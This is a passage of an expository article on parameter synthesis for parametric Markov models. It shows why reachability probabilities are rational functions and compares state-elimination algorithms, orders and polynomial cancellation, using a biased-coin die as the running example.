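# Parameter synthesis for parametric Markov decision processes: reachability probabilities as rational functions, and the limits of the method

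## Markov models with unknown probabilities

Parameter synthesis for Markov models is a branch of probabilistic model checking, a field of computer science which is used to compute how likely a system with random behaviour is to meet a requirement. Ordinarily, every probability in the model is a number. In parameter synthesis, some probabilities are unknown, such as p and 1−p, and the aim is to find which values make the system meet its requirement. Typical subjects are network protocols, fault-prone circuits and randomised algorithms.

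### Chance and choice

A Markov chain is a finite set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. The probabilities of leaving a state add up to 1 and depend only on that state, not on how the process reached it. For example, the tutorial for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, models Donald Knuth and Andrew Yao's algorithm for simulating a six-sided die with a fair coin as a Markov chain. The process begins in state s0, and the first flip leads to s1 or s2. From s1, the next flip leads to s3 or s4. From s4, one more flip yields "two" or "three". From s3, it yields "one" or returns the process to s1. The branch through s2 has the same structure and yields "four", "five" or "six". A roll takes 11/3 flips on average.

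The reachability probability of a target is the probability that the process ever enters the target from its start state. We can compute it by multiplying the probabilities along each path that ends in the target and adding up the products. The shortest path to "two" runs through s1 and s4 and takes three flips, so its probability is 1/8. The next shortest makes a detour from s1 to s3 and back, which adds two flips and lowers the probability to 1/32. Each further detour divides the probability by four, and the sum 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/128 + … is 1/6, as it should be for a die.

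A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a choice of action in each state, and the action determines the probabilities of the next step. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cloud service that tries to recover a failed request. The service admits the request with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses it. After admission, it can repair the fault locally or migrate the request to a backup.

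| Action | Succeeds | Returns to admission | Fails for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Migrate | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.46 |

A scheduler, also called a strategy or policy, is a rule that picks the action in each state. It removes all choice, so the MDP behaves as a Markov chain with its own reachability probability. Always repairing recovers the request with probability about 0.397, and always migrating with probability about 0.321. Migration is slightly more likely to succeed at the first attempt, but repair is more likely to succeed overall because a failed repair usually allows another attempt.

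Both of these schedulers are memoryless, meaning that they choose actions based only on the current state. A scheduler may also use the whole history or choose actions at random, but neither helps for reachability in an MDP with known probabilities. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020) recall in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* that there is always a memoryless scheduler without randomness that attains the highest probability, and another that attains the lowest. Only finitely many such schedulers exist, and an algorithm can find both the highest and lowest probabilities in polynomial time.

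### Where the unknowns come from

All of this assumes that the probabilities are known. Results can depend heavily on their values, as in the bounded retransmission protocol, which sends a file in chunks and resends a lost chunk only a limited number of times. In the PRISM case study, one channel loses 2% of the data frames and another loses 1% of the acknowledgements, so a single attempt to send a chunk fails with probability 1 − 0.98 · 0.99 = 0.0298. For a file of 16 chunks, with at most two retransmissions of each, the sender fails to report success with probability 0.000423. The loss rates of real channels may differ, and if both rates double, the probability of failure grows almost eightfold, to about 0.0033.

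Component failure rates raise the same difficulty. In *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022) discuss a multiplexed NAND circuit whose gates fail at unknown rates, and ask which rates keep the circuit's failure probability below 3/10. With two unknown rates, it took a few minutes to compute an exact map of which values meet this bound. Designers sometimes leave such rates open on purpose. Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues (2024) point out in *Parameter synthesis for Markov models* that the analysis can help designers choose between components from different manufacturers at an early stage.

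A parametric Markov chain (pMC) or parametric MDP (pMDP) is a Markov chain or MDP whose transition probabilities are polynomials, or ratios of polynomials, in finitely many parameters. In most benchmark models, these expressions are no more complicated than p and 1−p. The parameters are unknown but not random. A channel, for example, has one loss rate even if nobody has measured it. One can also put a probability distribution over the parameters, as in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (Chi, Turrini and colleagues, 2026). This distribution describes how configurations differ from one another, while the transition probabilities describe chance within a single configuration.

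In a parametric model, the same parameter can appear on several transitions, whereas an interval model gives every transition its own range of possible probabilities. Heck, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Parameter Lifting*, compare the two on a chain whose only path to the target has probability p(1−p)q, where p lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and q between 0.6 and 0.7. The highest possible value is 0.175, at p = 0.5 and q = 0.7. The corresponding interval chain allows 0.6 · 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.294, which no single p can produce because it would need p = 0.6 and 1−p = 0.7 at once. Interval models are easier to analyse, but their answers can be far too pessimistic.

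### The die with two biased coins

The Knuth-Yao die becomes parametric if two coins of unknown bias take the place of the fair one. The first coin comes up heads with probability p, the second with probability q, and the algorithm alternates between them. These are the moves that matter for "two":

| State | Coin | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | first | to s1, with p | to s2, with 1−p |
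| s1 | second | to s3, with q | to s4, with 1−q |
| s3 | first | back to s1, with p | "one", with 1−p |
| s4 | first | "three", with p | "two", with 1−p |

Suppose "two" must come up with probability at least 1/8. Fair coins meet this requirement, giving 1/6, but p = 2/5 and q = 7/10 give only 1/10. Larger values of q always lower the probability, because they make the process less likely to reach s4. Changing p has mixed effects, because the process needs heads from the first coin to get from s0 to s1 and tails from the same coin to get from s4 to "two", so a bias that helps at one point hurts at the other. Because of such trade-offs, one cannot in general decide whether a parametric model meets a requirement by setting each parameter to its most favourable extreme.

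### Values and regions

An instantiation assigns a concrete value to every parameter. It is well-defined if no transition has a negative probability and the transition probabilities from each state under each action sum to 1. A well-defined instantiation turns a parametric model into an ordinary one. For the die, any p and q between 0 and 1 give a well-defined instantiation, but p = 6/5 does not.

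A stronger condition is that every transition in the model has a positive probability. Values that satisfy it are called graph-preserving because they leave the model's graph unchanged. For the die, these are the values strictly between 0 and 1. At p = 0, the transitions from s0 to s1 and from s3 to s1 disappear, and "two" becomes impossible.

The distinction matters because probabilities can jump where the graph's shape changes. If p = q = 0.99, the die yields "one" with probability of about 0.49. If p = q = 1, the process alternates between s1 and s3 for ever and never yields a result. Heck and colleagues show a chain with a similar jump, for which checking all values from 0 to 1 gives a different result from checking the same range without its endpoints, for almost every threshold. Many methods therefore require graph-preserving values and treat the boundary values separately.

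A region is a set of parameter values, usually a box with an interval for each parameter. For a given requirement a region is accepting if every value in it meets the requirement, rejecting if every value fails it, and mixed if it contains both sorts (Junges and colleagues use the word "inconsistent"). The die has boxes of each kind:

- If both p and q lie between 2/5 and 3/5, the box is accepting, though only just. The lowest probability of "two" in it is 12/95, or about 0.126, at p = 2/5 and q = 3/5.
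- If p lies between 1/10 and 9/10 and q between 3/4 and 5/6, the box is rejecting. The probability of "two" never rises above 1/9.
- If p lies between 2/5 and 1/2 and q between 1/2 and 7/10, the box is mixed, for it contains both the fair coins and the failing pair 2/5 and 7/10.

The verdict depends on both the box and the threshold. With a threshold of 3/20, which much of the literature uses for this die, the first box is mixed because fair coins still pass but the corner with probability 12/95 does not.

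The union of two regions is accepting exactly when both regions are accepting, and the same holds for rejecting. It is therefore sound to split a large box into pieces, check each piece separately and combine the results.

### Four tasks

The easiest task is feasibility, which means finding one parameter value that meets the requirement. For the die, p = q = 1/2 works, and analysing an ordinary Markov chain confirms it. A guessed value can therefore establish a positive answer, but a negative answer requires a proof that the entire region is rejecting. The optimising version of the task is to find the value that gives the highest or lowest probability. The probability of "two" can get arbitrarily close to 1/4, with p = 1/2 and q near 0, but no graph-preserving value attains it.

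Region verification checks whether all values in a given region meet the requirement. Someone who wants a protocol to work on every reasonable channel needs to solve this problem rather than the previous one. Testing individual values can refute the claim but cannot prove it, since even a small region contains infinitely many values. If some values fail, the region is either rejecting or mixed, and a second check with the opposite requirement is needed to determine which.

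Neither task finds where the good values end. Exact partitioning divides the whole parameter space into the part that passes and the part that fails. For the die, the probability of "two" is a ratio of two polynomials in p and q, and the border is the curve where this ratio equals 1/8. If the first coin is fair, the border lies at q = 2/3. About 39% of the square of possible values passes.

Approximate partitioning covers most of the parameter space, say 95%, with simple accepting and rejecting regions and leaves the rest undecided. Junges and colleagues do this for the die with rectangles, at the threshold of 3/20. Because the border between accepting and rejecting regions is curved, the rectangles have to become smaller and smaller as they approach it. They can make the undecided part as small as desired, but rectangles alone cannot eliminate it. The resulting map of boxes is far easier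 to read and use than a formula of high degree, and computing it requires only repeated region verification.

### Some scheduler or every scheduler

A requirement on a parametric MDP is ambiguous until one says who makes the choices. The numbers in the cloud service example come from a parametric model in which admission has reliability p = 0.7 and a local repair succeeds with probability q = 0.4. Suppose the service must recover a request with probability at least 0.35. Repair achieves this and migration does not, so some scheduler meets the requirement, but not every scheduler does.

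The right reading depends on the system. If the operator decides between repair and migration, it is enough that a good scheduler exists. Often, however, the choices in an MDP represent things outside the designer's control, such as the order in which messages arrive or the moves of an attacker. A guarantee then has to hold for every scheduler. The literature calls the first reading angelic and the second demonic. For a single instantiation and a requirement of the form "at least", the angelic reading compares the highest reachability probability with the threshold, and the demonic reading compares the lowest. A requirement of the form "at most" reverses this.

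The definitions of accepting and rejecting regions depend on whether the reading is angelic or demonic. Under the angelic reading, a region is accepting if, for each parameter value in it, some scheduler meets the requirement. The scheduler may differ between values. The region is rejecting if every scheduler fails at every value. Under the demonic reading, a region is rejecting if, at each value, at least one scheduler fails.

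The order of "some" and "every" also matters. Van de Glind, Volk and Willemse (2026), in *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability*, treat the scheduler as a player and the parameters as moves by nature, either of which may help or hinder. The weakest of their four readings requires that some scheduler work at some parameter value, and the strongest requires that every scheduler work at every value. An intermediate reading requires a single scheduler that works throughout the region. An operator who must choose a scheduler before knowing the parameters needs this reading.

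## Why the probability of reaching a target is a ratio of two polynomials

The probability of rolling "two" with the two biased coins is p(1−q)(1−p)/(1−pq). We can derive this formula by solving a system of linear equations or by adding up the probabilities of all paths to the target. Both derivations work for every parametric Markov chain. They explain why the chain's solution function, which gives the reachability probability for each parameter value, is always rational (a ratio of two polynomials). In *Parametric Markov Chains*, Baier, Hensel and colleagues credit this observation to Daws and, independently, to Lanotte and colleagues.

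### One equation for each state

Each state s_i has a probability x_i of reaching the target. After one step from s_i, the process is in a successor state and has that state's probability of reaching the target. So x_i is the average of the successors' probabilities, weighted by the transition probabilities. The target has probability 1, and a state with no path to the target has probability 0.

If the target is "two", then s2 and all the other results of the die have probability 0. Four states remain:

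- x0 = p·x1
- x1 = q·x3 + (1−q)·x4
- x3 = p·x1
- x4 = 1−p

Substituting the last two equations into the second gives x1 = pq·x1 + (1−q)(1−p). x1 appears on both sides because the process can return from s3 to s1. Solving for x1 means dividing by 1−pq, and multiplying the result by p gives the formula above for x0.

In general the equations have the form x = Ax + b. The matrix A contains the probabilities of moving from one remaining state to another, and the vector b contains the probabilities of moving straight into the target. All entries are polynomials in the parameters. (If some transition probabilities are ratios of polynomials, we can multiply each equation by a common denominator.) Rearranged, the system is (I−A)x = b, where I is the identity matrix. For the die, the rows of I−A and b are:

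| State | x0 | x1 | x3 | x4 | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 1 | −p | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s1 | 0 | 1 | −q | −(1−q) | 0 |
| s3 | 0 | −p | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1−p |

Cramer's rule expresses each unknown as a quotient of two determinants. The denominator is det(I−A), and the numerator is the determinant of the same matrix with the unknown's column replaced by b. Computing a determinant takes only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the determinant of a matrix of polynomials is a polynomial. The quotient is therefore a rational function. For the die, det(I−A) is 1−pq, and replacing the first column with b gives the determinant p(1−q)(1−p).

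With fair coins, the formula gives (1/8)/(3/4) = 1/6. With p = 2/5 and q = 7/10, it gives 0.072/0.72 = 1/10. Both agree with the values in the previous section.

The equations are linear only if the parameters are treated as known. Junges and colleagues make this precise by defining the system over the field of rational functions. These functions follow the same rules of arithmetic as numbers, so the usual methods of linear algebra still apply. If p and q are also unknowns, products such as p·x1 make the system non-linear and much harder to solve.

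### Why the denominator is not zero

Cramer's rule works only if det(I−A) is not zero, so the states that cannot reach the target must be removed first. Suppose we kept the result "one" in the system. The process stays there forever, so its equation would be x = x, which any number satisfies. Setting this x to 1 instead of 0 would give another solution, the probability of rolling "one" or "two".

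Once those states are gone, the system x = Ax + b has a unique solution for all graph-preserving values. Let n be the number of remaining states. From each of them, some path of at most n steps leads to the target with positive probability. Let ε be the smallest of these path probabilities. Within any n steps, the process leaves the remaining states with probability at least ε, so the probability that it is still among them after kn steps is at most (1−ε)^k. This tends to 0 as k grows, and so do the entries of the powers of A. The difference z between any two solutions satisfies z = Az, and therefore z = A^m z for every m ≥ 1. Since the right-hand side tends to 0 as m grows, z must be 0. The system is square and has only one solution, so its determinant is non-zero.

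A computer can find the states to remove before any parameter values are chosen. Baier and colleagues note that whether a state can reach the target depends only on the graph, which is the same for all graph-preserving values.

The determinant is also positive, because det(I−tA) equals 1 at t = 0 and, by the same argument, never becomes zero as t rises to 1. We can therefore multiply a requirement by the denominator without reversing the inequality. For the die, "at least 1/8" becomes 8p(1−q)(1−p) ≥ 1−pq.

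### Adding up the paths

The same formula follows from adding up the paths, as the previous section did for fair coins. With biased coins, the shortest path to "two" has probability p(1−q)(1−p), and every detour from s1 to s3 and back contributes a further factor pq. The total is

p(1−q)(1−p) · (1 + pq + (pq)² + (pq)³ + …).

The series in brackets is geometric, and 1 + r + r² + … equals 1/(1−r) when r is between 0 and 1. With r = pq, we again get p(1−q)(1−p)/(1−pq). The denominator comes from the loop between s1 and s3.

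In a larger chain, loops can overlap or lie inside one another, and listing the paths becomes impractical. It is easier to deal with one state at a time, as Hahn, Hermanns and Zhang (2010), in *Probabilistic reachability for parametric Markov models*, do. Suppose the process enters a state with probability a, stays there for another step with probability c and leaves for a particular successor with probability b. Its probability of passing through to that successor is ab(1 + c + c² + …) = ab/(1−c). A direct transition with this probability can replace the detour through the state. Doing this may create new loops whose probabilities are themselves fractions, but sums, products and quotients of rational functions are again rational. A finite chain runs out of states after finitely many replacements, leaving a single rational function. (The next section turns this idea into an algorithm, and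 a later one shows that the answer need not be rational if there are infinitely many states.)

Repeatedly substituting x = Ax + b into itself recovers the path sum, x = b + Ab + A²b + …. The first term is the probability of reaching the target in exactly one step, the second in exactly two steps, and so on. The determinant det(I−A) can be written in terms of loops, closed routes that visit no state twice. It equals 1, minus the sum of the loops' probabilities, plus the sum of their products for all pairs of loops with no state in common, minus the sum of the products for all such triples, and so on. The die has a single loop among its remaining states, so its determinant is 1−pq.

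In tennis, a player at deuce who wins each point with probability p must get two points ahead to win the game. The score returns to deuce if each player wins one of the next two points, which can happen in two orders, each with probability p(1−p). Both of these loops pass through deuce, so there is no product to add, and the determinant is 1−2p(1−p). The player wins the game with probability p²/(1−2p(1−p)).

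If a chain has no loops before it reaches the target or a state that cannot reach it, only finitely many paths lead to the target. The sum of their probabilities is a polynomial, as *Reasoning with Probabilities* (2026) also notes. In the matrix version, we can order the states so that every transition leads to a later one. Then I−A has only 0s below the diagonal and 1s on it, so its determinant is 1. In an example by Junges and colleagues, the process reaches the target either directly, with probability 1−p, or in two steps, with probabilities p and q. The solution function is 1−p+pq.

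A time limit, like an absence of loops, leaves only finitely many paths, so the probability of reaching the target is a polynomial. For example, the die yields "two" within five flips with probability p(1−q)(1−p)(1+pq).

### How high the degree can be

The determinant of a matrix with n rows is a sum of products, each with n factors, one from every row. If the entries have degree at most d, each product has degree at most nd. Baier and colleagues use this to show that, with n states left in the system, the numerator and denominator of the solution function both have degree at most nd. For the die, n is 4 and d is 1, so the bound is 4, while the numerator actually has degree 3 and the denominator degree 2.

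Some chains reach the bound. If a process has to pass n states in a row, moving on from each with probability p and failing otherwise, it succeeds with probability pⁿ. In the bounded retransmission protocol from the previous section, let a be the loss rate for data frames and b the loss rate for acknowledgements. A single attempt fails with probability f = 1−(1−a)(1−b), a chunk fails after three failed attempts, and a file of 16 chunks fails with probability 1−(1−f³)^16, which is a polynomial of degree 96 in two parameters. According to Chi and colleagues, such high degrees are one reason the exact function is hard to compute.

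The degree in each single parameter is also bounded. If p appears only linearly in the transition probabilities, as in p and 1−p, each row of the matrix contributes at most one factor of p to a product, so the degree in p is at most the number of states at which p occurs.

### A parameter that occurs at only one state

If a parameter occurs at only one state, and only linearly, both determinants are linear in it. With the other parameters fixed, the solution function then has the form

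(a + bp)/(c + dp).

The derivative of (a + bp)/(c + dp) with respect to p is (bc − ad)/(c + dp)². The numerator does not contain p, so the derivative never changes sign. The reachability probability is therefore monotone in p, which means that it always rises, always falls or stays constant as p grows.

Junges and colleagues prove this with probabilities instead of determinants. Let u be the probability that the process, started in the state where the parameter occurs, reaches the target without first returning to that state, and let r be the probability that it returns before reaching the target. The total probability x of reaching the target satisfies x = u + rx, so x = u/(1−r). Both u and r are linear in the parameter, because it affects only the first step and all later steps, up to the target or the return, have constant probabilities. From any other starting state, the probability changes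 in the same direction as the parameter varies, because the process either reaches the target without visiting this state or arrives there and then reaches the target with probability x.

If we leave out the states that cannot reach "two", the parameter q occurs in the die only at s1, where u is (1−q)(1−p) and r is pq. The derivative of the full solution function with respect to q is −p(1−p)²/(1−pq)², which is negative whatever the value of p. In other models, the sign may depend on the other parameters, so raising a parameter can increase the probability of reaching the target for some of their values and decrease it for others.

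The parameter p occurs at s0, s3 and s4, and the probability of rolling "two" is not monotone in p. If q is 1/2, this probability is p(1−p)/(2−p), which rises from 0 at p = 0 to about 0.172 at p ≈ 0.586 and then falls back to 0 at p = 1. A slightly biased first coin, with p ≈ 0.586, therefore makes "two" more likely than a fair one does.

*Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?* (Spel, Junges and Katoen, 2019) explains such effects one state at a time. Raising p at a state moves probability from one successor to another, which helps if the second successor is more likely to reach the target. In the die, raising p helps at s0 and s3 but hurts at s4. If raising a parameter doesn't hurt at any state, the overall probability cannot fall.

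The probability of reaching the target may still be monotone in a parameter that occurs at several states. Spel and colleagues give two small chains without loops. In one, the probability is −p³+p²+p, which rises from p = 0 to p = 1. In the other, it is p+(1−p)², which falls from 0.79 at p = 0.3 to 0.75 at p = 0.5, then rises to 0.91 at p = 0.9. They also prove that deciding monotonicity is in general at least as hard as region verification. In *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* (2025), Engelen, Pérez and Rao reduce the monotonicity question to whether one state always has at least as good a chance of reaching the target as another.

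Monotonicity shrinks the region we have to search. To find the lowest probability of "two" in a box, we need only look at the edge where q is largest, which leaves one parameter to vary instead of two.

### Where the formula fails

All of this assumes graph-preserving parameter values. Suppose a state moves to the target with probability p and stays where it is with probability 1−p. Its equation is x = p + (1−p)x, which simplifies to px = p, so x = p/p = 1. This is correct for every positive p, because the process will eventually move, but at p = 0 it never moves and the true probability is 0.

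At p = 0 the equation becomes x = x, which has infinitely many solutions. The state can no longer reach the target and should have been removed, but it was kept because the graph of the parametric model still has the transition. The sum over paths, p + (1−p)p + (1−p)²p + …, is correctly 0, since every term is 0. The mistake comes from replacing this sum with the closed formula for a geometric series, which is valid only if the ratio 1−p is less than 1. The formula gives p/p, and after this is cancelled to 1, the result no longer shows that p = 0 is an exception.

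Sometimes the formula is undefined at the boundary. The die yields "one" with probability pq(1−p)/(1−pq), which becomes 0/0 at p = q = 1. No value assigned at that point would make the function continuous there. The probability is about 0.73 at p = 0.97 and q = 0.99, but about 0.24 at p = 0.99 and q = 0.97.

Hahn and colleagues prove that the formula remains correct when a transition vanishes, as long as every state can still reach the target. More generally, the formula is correct whenever det(I−A), before any cancelling, is not zero. Losing transitions cannot create new paths to the target, so the true probabilities still satisfy the equations, and a non-zero determinant means the equations have no other solution. For the die with q = 0, the determinant is 1 and the formula correctly gives p(1−p).

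To cover the boundary safely, Junges and colleagues split the region into parts on which the same transitions vanish. They delete those transitions and analyse each part as a smaller model of its own, in which all the values are graph-preserving. With two parameters between 0 and 1, there are nine parts: the interior of the square, its four sides without their endpoints, and its four corners. For the die, they give the following results:

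| Part of the square | Effect on the model | Probability of "two" |
|---|---|---|
| Interior | No transition vanishes | p(1−q)(1−p)/(1−pq) |
| Side q = 0 | s1 always leads to s4 | p(1−p) |
| Side q = 1 | s1 never leads to s4 | 0 |
| Side p = 0 | s0 never leads to s1 | 0 |
| Side p = 1 | s4 never leads to "two" | 0 |
| Four corners | "Two" is out of reach | 0 |

The smaller models are usually easier to analyse, but there can be many of them. In a model with k parameters and transition probabilities such as p and 1−p, each parameter can be 0, 1 or something in between, so there are up to 3^k parts. Ten parameters give up to 59,049 parts, and twenty give up to about 3.5 billion. Checking every part separately is impractical if many parameters can be 0 or 1. These values can often be left out because, as Hahn and colleagues point out, the parameters are frequently failure probabilities, and people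 are usually not interested in the case where a failure is impossible or certain.

### Expected costs

The same reasoning applies to expected rewards, which are quantities that add up until the process reaches the target, such as the time a protocol takes or the number of coin flips in a roll. The expected total from a state is the reward at that state plus the weighted average of the expected totals from its successors. This gives another linear system with the matrix I−A and a new right-hand side containing the rewards, so Cramer's rule again yields a rational function. If the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are unknown, the determinant is a number, and the expected total is a weighted sum of the rewards.

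For the die, suppose the target is any result and each flip counts as 1. From s1, the expected number of further flips is e = 2 + pq·e, because two flips either produce a result or, with probability pq, lead back to s1. Hence e = 2/(1−pq). With fair coins this is 8/3, and adding the first flip gives the average of 11/3 from the previous section.

These functions apply only when the process reaches the target with probability 1. Otherwise, Junges and colleagues treat the expected cost as infinite by convention. For the state that moves to the target with probability p and otherwise stays put, the expected number of steps is 1/p, which grows without limit as p approaches 0, even though the probability of reaching the target is 1 for every p above 0.

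## Computing the function by eliminating states

Cramer's rule proves that the solution function is a ratio of polynomials, but it is a poor way to compute that ratio. The determinant for n states expands into a sum of up to n! products, or up to 3,628,800 for ten states. Practical methods remove states one at a time and reroute their probability until a single step leads from the start to the target.

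### Paths as a regular expression

In 2004, Conrado Daws turned this idea into an algorithm by treating the chain as a finite automaton. An automaton moves from state to state as it reads letters, and it accepts a word if it ends in a final state. Daws used the transition probabilities as letters and the target as the final state, so each accepted word describes a path to the target. A single regular expression represents all these words. It puts letters in succession, separates alternatives with a plus sign, and marks with a star any part that may occur zero or more times.

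For the die, let a be the move from s0 to s1, b the move from s1 to s3, c the move back to s1, d the move from s1 to s4, and e the move from s4 to "two". The paths to "two" are then

a(bc)\*de.

We turn this into a probability by replacing each letter with its transition probability, succession with multiplication, the plus sign with addition, and r\* with 1/(1−r), the sum of the geometric series. The result is p · 1/(1−pq) · (1−q)(1−p), which is the formula from the previous section.

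State elimination is a standard way to find such an expression in automata theory. Suppose a transition labelled u enters a state, a loop labelled v returns to it, and a transition labelled w leaves it. We can remove the state if we add a direct transition labelled uv\*w. If the state has several predecessors and successors, we must add one transition for each pair, and each new label contains v. The next removal copies these longer labels.

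This copying makes the method stall. Hahn and colleagues cite a result by Gruber and Johannsen that the expression for an automaton with n states can reach a length of n^Θ(log n), where Θ(log n) means that the exponent grows in proportion to log n. This is faster than any fixed power of n but slower than exponential growth. Hahn and colleagues also saw the problem in practice. For a server that polls several stations in turn, the expression had length 191 with four stations and 32,011 with eight. The solution function had only 7 terms with four stations and 15 with eight, so nearly all of the expression was repetition.

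### Functions on the transitions

In 2009, Hahn and colleagues published a remedy that skips the regular expression and labels the transitions with rational functions from the start. Unlike regular expressions, these functions can be simplified after every step by cancelling terms, merging equal terms, and evaluating products of constants such as 0.5 · 0.4.

The algorithm first discards all states that the process cannot reach from the start and all states that cannot reach the target. It then picks a state s other than the start and the target. For each predecessor s1 and each successor s2 of s, it replaces the transition probability P(s1,s2) by

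P(s1,s2) + P(s1,s) · P(s,s2) / (1 − P(s,s)).

The first term is the probability of going directly from s1 to s2, which may be zero, and the second is the probability of the detour through s described in the previous section. After updating every pair, the algorithm deletes s and picks another state, until only the start s0 and the target remain. If s0 then has a self-loop, the algorithm divides the probability of moving from s0 to the target by 1 − P(s0,s0).

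In the die, the states left after the first clean-up are s0, s1, s3, s4 and "two". Removing s4, s3 and s1 in this order takes three updates:

| State removed | From | To | New transition probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| s4 | s1 | "two" | (1−q)(1−p) |
| s3 | s1 | s1 | pq |
| s1 | s0 | "two" | p(1−q)(1−p)/(1−pq) |

Removing s3 replaces the path from s1 to s3 and back with a loop at s1. Only the last step requires division, and its result is the solution function.

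Hahn and colleagues prove that removing a state s does not change the probability of reaching the target. Each path in the smaller chain corresponds to a family of paths in the larger one, which differ only in how often they visit s between one remaining state and the next. The product of the updated transition probabilities along the smaller chain's path equals the total probability of that family.

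Removing a state involves at most n² pairs of states, so the whole computation takes on the order of n³ arithmetic operations. However, these operations are on functions, and they become slower as the functions grow. In the worst case the final function is as large as Daws's expression would be, so the new method has no theoretical advantage. Hahn and colleagues argue that this case arises essentially only if every transition has its own parameter, and that models rarely have more than a handful of parameters.

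Working with functions also makes expected rewards easier to compute. Computing them requires weighting each path's reward by its probability, but a regular expression no longer shows the probabilities of individual paths. State elimination can update rewards along with probabilities. The reward for a detour through s is the rewards on the way in and out, plus the reward for one round of the loop times the expected number of rounds, P(s,s)/(1 − P(s,s)). If there is also a direct transition, the new reward is the average of the direct and detour rewards, weighted by the probabilities of the two routes. For the expected number of flips from s1 to any result of the die, this gives 2 + 2pq/(1−pq), which simplifies to the 2/(1−pq) of the previous section.

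### The same steps as Gaussian elimination

State elimination solves the linear equations from the previous section. In the equation for s, x_s equals P(s,s)·x_s plus the sum of P(s,s2)·x_s2 over the other successors s2. Solving for x_s divides each coefficient P(s,s2) by 1 − P(s,s). When we substitute the result into the equation for a predecessor s1, the coefficient of x_s2 there becomes P(s1,s2) + P(s1,s)·P(s,s2)/(1 − P(s,s)), which is the update rule.

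Gaussian elimination does the same with the rows of the matrix I−A. In the die, the row for s3 gives −p·x1 + x3 = 0, and the row for s1 gives x1 − q·x3 − (1−q)·x4 = 0. Adding q times the first equation to the second removes x3 and leaves (1−pq)·x1 − (1−q)·x4 = 0. The diagonal entry 1−pq is 1 minus the probability of the loop that appeared at s1 when we removed s3.

A standard equation solver finds the probabilities for all states, whereas state elimination can drop a state once no transitions lead to it. Junges and colleagues point out that this saves work if we only want the probability from the initial state.

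They also describe a variant that works on all states at once. It squares the transition matrix, so that one new step covers two old ones, then removes the resulting loops, and repeats both operations until every transition leads to the target or a dead end. This suits models stored as decision diagrams, a compact encoding that handles many similar transitions together. The variant was clearly slower than the others on their benchmarks, but it can handle some enormous models with a very regular structure, such as one of the Bluetooth protocol.

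### The order of elimination

The order of removal does not affect the answer, but it can affect the amount of work enormously. Suppose we start the die with s1. It has two predecessors, s0 and s3, and two successors, s3 and s4, so removing it takes four updates. Removing s3 then gives the transition from s0 to s4 the probability

p(1−q) + pq · p(1−q)/(1−pq),

which we have to simplify to p(1−q)/(1−pq). A sixth update removes s4. The earlier order needed only three updates and no simplification. In a large chain the effect compounds, because each new transition adds a predecessor or successor to a state that is still waiting for removal.

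Finding the best order in which to eliminate states is hard. When converting an automaton to a regular expression, choosing the order that gives the shortest expression is NP-hard, even if the automaton has no loops. This result does not carry over directly to parametric chains. Junges and colleagues consider the problem even more intricate for chains, because the computation each step requires also depends on the size and structure of the rational functions.

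Programs therefore rely on rules of thumb. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, offers several:

- The simplest orders follow the sequence in which the program generated the states, forwards or backwards.
- Others follow the structure of the graph, for instance its strongly connected components, which are the largest sets of states that can all reach one another.
- An order called Regex, which comes from work on regular expressions, prefers states with few incoming transitions.
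- Two orders called SPen and DPen prefer states whose transitions carry simple functions, as measured by degree and number of terms. SPen ranks the states once at the beginning, while DPen updates the ranking as the functions change.

Junges and colleagues compared 18 configurations: state elimination with seven orders, the matrix-squaring variant and Gaussian elimination, each with and without first merging equivalent states. One test was Herman's protocol, in which processes in a ring pass tokens until only one is left. With seven processes, the chain has 129 states and a single parameter. Eleven configurations computed the function, most of them within about a second, and the other seven had not finished after an hour.

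These configurations differ in more than their order, so the order alone may not explain all seven failures. Baier and colleagues isolated the effect of order better by running state elimination with fourteen orders on a version of the bounded retransmission protocol that gives 3,964 equations. The fastest order took 0.71 seconds, the slowest one to finish took about 22 minutes, and at least one other exceeded the 30-minute limit.

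No elimination order is best for every model. In the comparison by Junges and colleagues, DPen was the only configuration that solved all 18 test instances, but Regex was slightly faster overall and was more often the fastest. For a difficult model, it is therefore sensible to try several orders, possibly in parallel.

### Cancelling common factors

Adding two fractions multiplies their denominators, so the degrees grow quickly unless we cancel common factors. Junges and colleagues give an example of how such factors arise. A process moves between two states with probability q in each direction. Otherwise, it goes from the first state to the target, or from the second to a dead end. Removing the second state creates a loop with probability q² at the first, so the process reaches the target from there with probability (1−q)/(1−q²). Since 1−q² is (1−q)(1+q), this simplifies to 1/(1+q). Without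 this cancellation, we would have to carry the factor 1−q through every later step.

With one parameter, Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two polynomials by repeated division with remainder. Combined with state elimination, this gives a polynomial-time method for chains with a single parameter. With several parameters, the coefficients of one parameter are themselves polynomials in the others, and they can grow large during the computation even if the greatest common divisor is small.

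Baier and colleagues measured the time spent searching for common divisors on small chains in which every state leads to every other and each transition has its own parameter. With 5 states and 30 parameters, the usual methods spent more than 99% of their time on these searches. They ran fewer than 150, but a single search could take 9 to 16 seconds. Even with one parameter, the searches can take up most of the time if there are enough of them. For Herman's protocol with nine processes, about 30,000 searches took up 85 to 90% of the time, although none lasted longer than 130 milliseconds.

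One answer is to keep polynomials factored. Jansen, Corzilius and colleagues (2013), in *Accelerating Parametric Probabilistic Verification*, store a product such as (1−p)(1−q) as a list of factors instead of multiplying it out to 1−p−q+pq. To multiply two polynomials, their program merges the lists. To find common divisors, it first looks for factors that occur in both lists, which is fast. It then runs the slow search only on pairs of remaining factors, skipping any pair in which both are known to be irreducible. When a search finds a divisor, the program splits the factors accordingly, which makes later comparisons easier. Addition benefits least, because the program can set aside the factors that both summands share but has to multiply out the rest.

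### Elimination without fractions

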